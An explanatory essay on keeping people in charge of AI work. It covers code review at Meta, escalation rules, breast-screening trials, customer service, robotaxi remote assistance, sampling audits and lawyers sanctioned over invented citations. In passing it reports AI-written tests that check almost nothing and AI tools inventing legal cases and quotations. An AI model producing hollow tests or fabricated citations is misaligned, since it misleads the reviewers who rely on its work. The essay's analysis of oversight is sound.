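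Small changes are easier for both people and AI to review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% said they encountered pull requests that were too large at least half the time, and Yang and colleagues found that agents catch fewer bugs in large or mixed changes. A team can set a size limit and have the agent split anything above it. But splitting can hide a fault that appears only when the pieces are combined. One pull request might subtract a discount when the customer enters a code, and another might subtract it when the checkout calculates the total. Each looks correct alone, but together they subtract the discount twice. The reviewer therefore needs to see the overall plan as well as the individual piece. Splitting also raises the count of merged pull requests without any extra work being done, which is a problem at a company that has made the count its target.

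Tests can replace some of the reading, because a reviewer can look at what they cover without following every line of code. But tests can pass while the code is wrong. Suppose the online shop charges 10% tax and must subtract discounts before adding it. The agent gets the order wrong, then tests its work with a 20%-off code on a $100 purchase. The correct total is $88, and the faulty code also produces $88, because the order doesn't affect the total when the discount is a percentage. With a code for $20 off, the correct total is still $88, but the faulty code charges $90. A reviewer could find the gap by reading only the tests and checking which kinds of discount are missing.

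When an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Newman and colleagues' interviewees also described AI-written tests that checked almost nothing or fitted the existing code too closely. One recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in the view people nearly always use for their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix. In the survey, 34% of respondents said they met poorly tested changes more often and 34% said less often, so testing has not clearly got worse overall. Tests are better evidence when someone other than the coding agent chooses the cases and works out the expected results, for example from past orders. The reviewer can also deliberately remove the discount from the code and check that a test fails.

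Automated review suits routine faults such as a missing error check or an unsafe database query. But in Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said that the comments were too long or complicated at least half the time. Developers who have seen many useless comments tend to ignore later ones.

Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes believed a misleading description of the change, so their check was not fully independent. Even with the best model, the reviewers ran the code in under 10% of steps. Instructions to explore the project more thoroughly improved detection by 5.8% for about 10% more money. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, so it makes sense to try better instructions first.

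### Human review by risk

With these filters in place, a team can reserve human reading for the changes most likely to do harm. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system that does this at the company where they work. A change written by one of Meta's AI tools typically passes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law, and changes from tools that Meta has not vetted.
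2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in the live product. Depending on the tool's record, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes go further.
3. An AI reviewer reads the change and looks for safe features, such as the removal of unused code, and risky ones, such as a security weakness. It must find only safe ones and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
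4. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then joins the main code.

If a change fails a step, it goes to a human reviewer. The default is stricter for code written by people, where only the safest 5% can skip review before merging. Meta also limits how many changes agents can merge in a day under one set of instructions, and normally requires 60 days without an incident before those instructions qualify.

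The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Meta reports that the changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. But the system picks out low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents however Meta reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the statistical model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would contain the remaining 40%, so their incident rate would be only about 7% of the flagged group's, even if both groups were reviewed the same way. Meta's figures are good evidence that it can identify changes that rarely cause trouble, but not that its AI reviewer would do as well as people on the rest.

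Sorting by risk fails when a dangerous change looks safe. A one-line edit to a tax rate can affect every order in the shop, and a model trained on past incidents may miss a new kind of danger. Mistakes in the low-risk group can also stay hidden because nobody reads it, so a team needs to audit a random sample. Teams also face pressure to enlarge that group. Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. It reports no loss of safety, but its comparison over time can't rule one out.

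### Dividing 40 hours of review

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review and 100 changes that need 30 minutes each. That is 50 hours of work, so the team can review only 80 changes properly. Its agents then double the number of changes to 200, which would take 100 hours to review. Suppose also that 5% of changes contain a serious fault and that a 30-minute review catches 60% of these faults. These numbers and those that follow are invented.

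Before the increase, the 100 changes contain five serious faults. If the team reviews 80 changes in order of arrival, on average it sees four of the faults, catches 2.4 and lets 2.6 through. After the number of changes doubles, there are ten faults and the team still catches 2.4, so 7.6 get through, almost three times as many as before.

The team could divide its 40 hours differently:

| Approach to 200 changes | Changes a person reviews | Faults caught, out of 10 |
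|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes each, in order of arrival | 80 | 2.4 |
| 12 minutes each | 200 | 3.0 |
| 30 minutes each, riskiest first | 80 | 4.8 |
| Riskiest first, after automated review of everything | 80 | 5.0 to 7.4 |

The second row assumes that a 12-minute review catches 30% of faults. The third assumes that the 80 riskiest changes contain eight of the ten faults. If they contained fewer than five, the team would catch more faults by skimming everything, so it needs some evidence that its sorting works before relying on it.

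In the last row, the automated review catches half of all faults. This rate is set well below the best result in Yang and colleagues' test to allow for private code. The total is a range because it depends on how many of the same faults people and the automated review catch. If people found only faults that the automated review had already caught, the total would stay at five. It would reach 7.4 if the two caught faults independently, but in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, people and the automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

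Checks by authors would also help, but at ten minutes for each of 200 changes, they would take 33 hours a week. That is nearly as much time as the team has for review, though it would be spread across more people. To read all 200 changes properly, the team would need author checks and smaller changes to cut the average review from 30 minutes to 12 without lowering its catch rate.

A team whose changes all affect payments may have none it can safely leave unread. If it can't add reviewers or shorten the reviews, it should limit its agents to 80 changes a week.

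## Deciding which cases a person must see

A software team that can't read every change reserves its reviewers for the risky ones. Clinics, call centres and taxi fleets must likewise choose which patients, customers and journeys need a person's attention. Whoever designs the work decides when the AI system should escalate a case, or pass it to a person.

Suppose that the online shop also uses an AI system to answer customers' messages. It could escalate a message for any of these reasons:

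| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The refund is over $200 | Small errors that recur thousands of times, and serious cases that look minor at first |
| Low confidence | The system scores its answer below a set level | Confident errors |
| A fixed rule | The message mentions an injury or a lawyer | Cases that nobody foresaw, or that the customer words differently |
| The system's request | The system finds two conflicting delivery records and asks for help | Misunderstandings that the system does not recognise |
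| The customer's request | The customer asks for a person | Customers who believe a wrong answer, or give up |

Confidence scores apply to every case, including those that no rule covers, but they can miss errors caused by outdated information. If a shop shortens its returns period and nobody updates the documents the system uses, the system will give the old period with high confidence to every customer who asks, and none of those answers will be sent to a person for review.

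A single confidence level for all cases is also a mistake, because errors differ in cost. Escalating a case is worthwhile when

chance of an error × chance that the person corrects it × cost of the error > cost of the review.

Suppose a review costs a shop $4 and the reviewer corrects 80% of wrong answers. If a wrong delivery date costs the shop $20, a person should see the answer only when the chance of an error exceeds 25%. If a mistaken refund costs $500, the threshold falls to 1%. Few systems can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 2% chance, so the shop should send every large refund to a person and use confidence scores to decide which answers to review when mistakes cost less.

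### Breast screening with one reader or two

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although most show nothing suspicious. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which women needed the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

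AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a news report for Australian doctors, describes a study in which AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every examination, and a second also read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

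Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the trial's detection and workload results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the missed cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial measured missed cancers through interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round.

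| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (cancers found at screening as a share of those plus interval cancers) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

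Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. They recalled only 83 more women, so false alarms hardly changed.

The result on missed cancers is less certain. The researchers set out to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20% with AI, and they did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AusDoc's headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% therefore goes beyond what the trial established.

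The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference of 11 is small compared with the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found in the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. All of them count toward sensitivity, so part of its rise could come from finding cancers that did not need to be found.

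The trial also tested the sorting and the marked images together, so its totals don't show the effect of each. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, while removing the second reader may have led them to miss a few. A clinic that copied the sorting without the marks might not get the same result.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review published in 2026, covers MASAI and two other trials that gave AI different jobs. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone also did about as well. In AI-STREAM, in South Korea, radiologists who already worked alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review calculates a combined result for the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions.

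### Routine use in Germany

In PRAIM, a study of routine breast cancer screening at 12 German sites, two radiologists still read each examination, and AI was used to direct their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women's examinations, read by 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which sells the AI system.

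The system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists using it could see the tag in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. Radiologists first read these without any help. If they judged an examination unsuspicious, the system showed an alert, marked the area that had triggered it and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists therefore formed their own opinion before seeing an alert, which makes automation bias less likely.

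The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right, because finding out takes years of follow-up.

Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures are adjusted; the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software let them zoom in on all four images at once. The AI group therefore contained more of the easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that compared similar examinations read by similar pairs of radiologists.

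About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. PRAIM has no results yet on interval cancers, so it can't show whether finding more of these tumours prevented later illness.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15% relative to the control group, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher. These results make a good case for a trial of skipping those examinations. But radiologists found cancer in 45 of the examinations tagged normal, 20 of them in the AI group, and a programme that skipped them would have to accept missing such cancers.

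### AI alone, a person alone, or both

One way to handle an uncertain case is to show the AI's prediction to the person reviewing it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed past patients' chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray by itself, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers took the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

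The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. This is a problem for a system that sends its uncertain cases to a person along with its predictions, because those are the predictions that reduce accuracy.

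Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and also treated it as separate evidence, although the AI and the radiologists had looked at the same X-rays. Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a condition, and that the radiologist and the AI each see a faint shadow and put the chance of disease at 30%. If the AI has noticed only the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. But because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the AI seems to offer new evidence of disease. A radiologist who gave that evidence full weight would raise the estimate to about 62%. With the weights that the researchers estimated from the experiment, the estimate would rise to about 40%.

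The researchers then worked out the best way to diagnose each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Many more would have gone to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment.

The gain from this kind of sorting may be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used data from the same experiment to choose among the three options case by case. When radiologists' time was treated as free, this improved accuracy by about 0.025 on a 0-to-1 scale over using the best single option for every case. As the cost of their time rose, the method eventually sent every case to the AI.

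The division of cases between people and AI will also shift as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that if people keep ignoring the overlap between their own information and the AI's, a good enough AI will do better alone than with their help. If the overlap is large, this happens as soon as the AI becomes better than the person. In the same model, people who combine the information correctly always improve on what the AI would do alone.

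These results are not enough reason for hospitals to stop showing AI predictions to doctors. The experiment used an image classifier from 2019, and 48% of the radiologists improved with its help. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's marks and the results were good, though the task was different and the radiologists had months to get used to the system. PRAIM's safety net suggests a compromise in which the person decides first and sees the AI's opinion only if it disagrees, but neither study tested that order against the alternatives.

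### What people do when the AI defers

Designers often assume that a person who receives an escalated case will handle it as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and each condition needs its own treatment.

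The clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with it. For half of them, the AI showed all its predictions. For the rest, it withheld the predictions likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. The results below cover only the conditions the system selected for withholding.

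| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI deferred, unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. They may have assumed that a patient didn't have heart failure if the AI made no prediction about it, even though each of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. Or they may have been thinking about the conditions that the AI did mention. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of the effect, but they were also more likely to be physicians, so experience may not be the reason.

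The study used written cases online, and a doctor at a bedside might be more careful. Real systems are also worse at identifying their own errors than the one in the study. Still, the wording of a handover evidently affects the doctor's decision. A message such as "not assessed: check for heart failure" might work better than a deferral, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test it. A hospital could also withhold all the AI's predictions for that patient until the doctor has made a first assessment.

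### Customer service

A company can let customers escalate their own cases. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person.

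The assistant kept growing after this change, which the press often described as a retreat from AI. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. The company had changed its mind about the people behind the assistant and now presented them as part of the service it wanted to offer.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and the bank was offering staff overtime. In August, the bank admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the decision, apologised, and let the staff keep their jobs.

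A company can easily misjudge how many people it needs if it counts the conversations that AI handles. Suppose a firm receives 900 enquiries a day, of which 600 are simple and take four minutes each, while 300 are difficult and take 12. If the AI handles all the simple ones, it takes two-thirds of the conversations but only 40 of the 100 hours of work. The remaining 60 hours are also harder, because staff no longer get easy calls between the difficult ones. If the AI first spends five minutes failing to help each of the other 300 customers, they may already be annoyed when they reach staff.

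Many firms track the share of conversations that end without an employee stepping in, often called the containment rate. This rate counts a customer who gave up as a success. The number of customers who return with the same problem within a week is a better measure, and Klarna reported in 2024 that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. But a customer who received a plausible wrong answer may not come back for months, if at all. A company that relies on customers to ask for a person therefore still needs to check some of the conversations where the customer didn't ask.

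### Robotaxis that ask for advice

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it escalates to a remote worker. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its version in 2024. When the car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, it sends a question to the worker, who can see live video from its cameras. The worker answers the question or suggests a route but does not steer. The car's software stays in control and can reject the suggestion.

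This arrangement avoids much of the takeover problem that Bainbridge described. The remote worker does not have to regain awareness of the road within seconds, and a slow connection does not cause a crash, because the car can wait. But the car, like a coding agent, does not request help when it has high confidence in a wrong judgment, so its software still has to prevent collisions without a person.

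In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. So few people can serve so many cars only if the cars seldom need help at once. If each car requested help every two hours and each request took one minute to answer, one assistant would spend about 22 minutes of every hour helping 43 cars. If something made every car request help every ten minutes, the assistant would have 258 minutes of work per hour.

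Requests for human help can surge all at once, so average demand is a poor basis for staffing. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation, and that the sudden rise in requests had caused delays. Requesting confirmation would have been sensible at a single broken light. A call centre has the same problem when a payment system fails and thousands of customers ask for a person. A firm also has to decide what the system should do when nobody answers.

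### Sampling the cases nobody sees

Whatever triggers escalation, some errors will remain in the cases that nobody escalates. Among the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, those that used a language model to judge their agents' work had it score its confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the low-scoring responses, and the team also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones for missed errors. One of these teams had an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. Some agents that dealt with people outside the company also needed a person's approval at critical steps.

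The random sample matters because without it the experts read only low-scoring answers and cannot tell how many errors the scores miss. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the experts read the 200 with the lowest scores, which contain 40 of the errors. They find an error in one of every five answers they read and may conclude that the scores work well. The scores do work fairly well, but the experts do not see the 20 errors in the other 800 answers.

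A team can estimate how many errors remain by carefully checking a random sample of the cases that nobody reviewed. If 1% of the unreviewed cases are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and the chance is smaller if the error rate is higher. A team that checks 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a team using this method would wrongly conclude that it was below 1% at most one time in 20.

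For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives a good approximation of the highest plausible error rate. The exact requirements are:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases to check without finding an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the team finds one error in 300 cases, the highest plausible error rate rises to about 1.6%, but the true rate may still be below 1%. Even a system with an error rate of 0.2% would produce at least one error in 45% of such audits. The team should investigate the error and extend the sample before concluding that the system has failed.

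The main limitation of auditing a sample is that it can miss rare but severe errors. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 5,800, and may have missed others. A random audit of 300 of these examinations would have about a 95% chance of missing all 45. The auditors could then correctly report an error rate below 1%, which would still allow more than 2,600 missed cancers among the tagged examinations. To show that the rate was below one in 5,800, they would need to check about 17,500 examinations without finding a cancer. For errors like these, it is more practical to sample the most dangerous kinds of case more heavily and to track later outcomes, as MASAI did with interval cancers.

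The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If they notice only 60%, an audit of 300 clean cases rules out an error rate of about 1.7%, and the team needs about 500 clean cases to rule out 1%. Ideally, the auditor should form their own answer before seeing the AI's, for the reasons shown in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The sample also has to be random. If staff pick cases that are quick to check, or take all 300 from one quiet day, the result applies only to cases like those.

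A change to the system makes an old audit unreliable. Vara updated the AI models three times during the 20 months of PRAIM, and a clean sample from one version would not have shown that the next was equally good. An audit can also become unreliable because the cases change, for example when fraudsters learn which invoices pass without review or when the shop changes its returns policy.

The audit may take a small organisation a surprising amount of work. Suppose the head of accounts at the online shop wants to stop checking the agent's 600 draft payments each month. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of one month's drafts are wrong, she would have to check 235 of them and find no errors, which is nearly 40% of the work she hoped to avoid. If she checked 50 a month, she would reach 300 in six months, but she would have to start counting again if the shop changed the model or the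 agent's instructions.

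## Who answers for the result

At the online shop, the agent drafts the supplier payments and the head of accounts releases them. Releasing a payment is a sign-off, which means that a named person formally accepts responsibility for a piece of work. If the shop pays a forged invoice, the owner will ask the head of accounts why.

Her sign-off protects the shop only if she could have caught the forgery. She needs to see the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, since the agent's summary could repeat the agent's mistake. She has to know the suppliers well enough to notice when something is odd. She also needs enough time. If the shop allows her five hours a month for 600 drafts, she has 30 seconds for each. Finally, she needs the authority to refuse a payment that the owner wants to go out today.

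Advisers to companies make similar points. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm and argues that companies should name the person responsible for a decision and let them object without penalty, because otherwise nobody will object. At Cognizant, an IT services company, some agents cannot complete certain transactions, such as those that need legal review, until a person approves them. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls approvers who lack time, context or expertise "decorative trim". It recommends random manual checks that reviewers can't predict, and stopping rules that treat a halt as normal. These are opinions, but court records show in detail what happens when people sign without checking.

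### Invented citations in court

A lawyer who signs a brief answers for its contents, including the cases it cites. Language models sometimes invent cases. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they submitted cases invented by ChatGPT and then defended them. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks court decisions worldwide that deal with such material.

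Charlotin's database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five cases a day, although some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, since many courts only issued a warning. The median was $3,000 among entries that gave a sum of money. Far more lawyers now use AI and judges have learned to look for fakes, so the rise doesn't show that lawyers are becoming more careless. Nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed.

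The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) how sign-off failed at a law firm representing three asylum seekers. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the firm's legal arguments and found cases to support them. The firm banned the graduates from using generative AI and told them to check their citations. A licensed attorney reviewed and signed each brief but didn't normally check the citations, and no licensed attorney read the cited cases.

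The opening brief cited two cases that did not exist and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. The government's lawyers did not point this out in their reply. A second attorney at the firm found the two false cases while preparing for the hearing, and the first attorney told the court that they were typing errors. He offered two real cases with similar names as replacements, but neither supported the argument. At the hearing, the second attorney denied several times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Both attorneys later accepted that AI was probably the source.

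The judges fined the attorneys $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months. They stressed that the offence was signing and filing briefs that cited invented cases, not using AI, and that the attorneys would have broken the rules even if a person had invented the cases. The judges added that the penalty might have been lighter if the attorneys had made an immediate and honest correction.

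The attorney who signed the brief had the knowledge and authority to reject it, and he could have looked up the cited cases. The firm's ban on AI may have made matters worse, since both attorneys said the ban was why they had not suspected AI. A ban that nobody enforces can make a reviewer less careful. The clients won their appeal anyway, so a good result does not prove that somebody checked the work.

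Another lawyer relied on AI to do the checking. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and that 14 of its 60 cases did not exist. He told a co-defendant's lawyer that his tools could not verify some citations, then asked him to check the corrected draft. That lawyer reported the errors. Two later filings also contained false citations. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on its defence. In October 2026, she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him.

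Sometimes the person whose name is on a document has not seen it. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer let others use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One of the papers still contained an AI tool's note introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text".

### What lawyers now have to verify

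California has since turned these expectations into a statute, SB 574, which takes effect in January 2027. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) describes two separate duties. A lawyer who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, regardless of who or what supplied it.

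Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) interprets the law to mean that the responsible lawyer cannot rely solely on somebody else's check. Under that reading, a firm could still have unlicensed graduates find the cases, but it could no longer treat their check as enough. The law also forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to AI but doesn't define "delegate", so courts will have to decide how much AI help is allowed.

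Suppose a lawyer personally checking a brief needs one minute to confirm that each cited case exists and ten to read the relevant pages. For 60 citations, the first check takes one hour and the second takes ten. The quicker check misses real cases that do not support the argument. The Ninth Circuit thought these might do more harm in the long run than invented cases because they are harder to notice. Its order, as quoted by Steptoe, requires a competent lawyer to "read and reason" as well as confirm that the citations are real.

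The rules are looser elsewhere. Vaquill notes that the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered making lawyers certify their use of AI but decided against it. The American Bar Association's ethics guidance requires managing lawyers to set a clear AI policy but lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. The firm in *Lnu* has hired a licensed attorney to read every brief its graduates write.

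Lack of time is a poor defence. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found three lawyers in breach of their duties over false citations, including one who said he had received the brief at the last minute. He took responsibility for it anyway and was not fined. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two.

### Consultants and auditors

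Consultants' reports usually have less hostile readers than court briefs. In 2025, Deloitte produced a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, found references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. One reference named one of his colleagues as the author of a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

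Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative AI tool, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge remained concerned because in some places several real references had replaced a single invented one, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. The lawyers in *Lnu* had also looked for real cases to fit an argument they had already filed. Anyone signing off a report should therefore ask which source a claim came from, because a writer can usually find a citation afterwards.

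Auditors describe a similar division of work. In CNA's *More Singapore workers managing bots as firms ramp up AI use*, a senior manager at the accounting firm EY says that AI agents analyse his staff's working papers in about three minutes, while a detailed review would take him about two hours. EY's head of assurance in Singapore says that regulators still expect human judgement and that there is almost no tolerance for AI errors.

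The manager's comparison leaves out the time he needs to check the analysis. If he spends 30 minutes comparing the agents' main findings with the original papers, he still saves almost an hour and a half. If he reads only the analysis before signing, he saves more time but has little basis for a professional judgement, because any important item the agents overlooked would be missing from the analysis.

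### Denials signed in bulk

Many American states required a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer could reject it on medical grounds. The 2023 ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* described a system called PxDx, which compared the code for a patient's test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, the claim went to a doctor employed by Cigna, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

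According to the internal records ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full-time for the two months. By choosing how many doctors to employ, the company also determined how much time they had for each claim.

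Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool without AI, covered common and inexpensive procedures, and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The reviews could still leave patients with the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor who signs in about a second cannot be exercising medical judgement on an individual patient.

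The allegations against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concern whether staff had the authority to disagree with a tool's predictions. One of its subsidiaries used the tool, nH Predict, to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. Applied to each patient, that would allow a change of less than five hours in a 20-day stay. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that its coverage decisions followed the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Patients' families sued, saying that nine in ten appealed denials were overturned. But very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so this is not the error rate for all denials.

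### Laws that require a human decision

California responded with SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law sets no minimum review time, but a one-second review is very hard to defend when the reviewer must consider all of this evidence. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a separate 2026 law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

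In September 2026, California extended the idea to employment with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version the year before. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports his objection that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on employers using harmless tools. The new law covers only discipline and dismissal. *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions.

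The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, they must:

- have a person corroborate the decision;
- drop the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading;
- tell the employee in writing that the system was the main basis for the decision, that a person reviewed it, and whom to contact;
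- describe the employee's own data if the employee asks.

The second requirement gives the reviewer real power, since the employer cannot use an output the reviewer has rejected. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision either with new evidence or with the same data the system used. Suppose a delivery company's system recommends dismissing a driver for late deliveries, and the clock in his scanner is an hour fast. A reviewer who reads only the scanner records will conclude that he was late. A reviewer who talks to the driver or a few customers will probably find the mistake.

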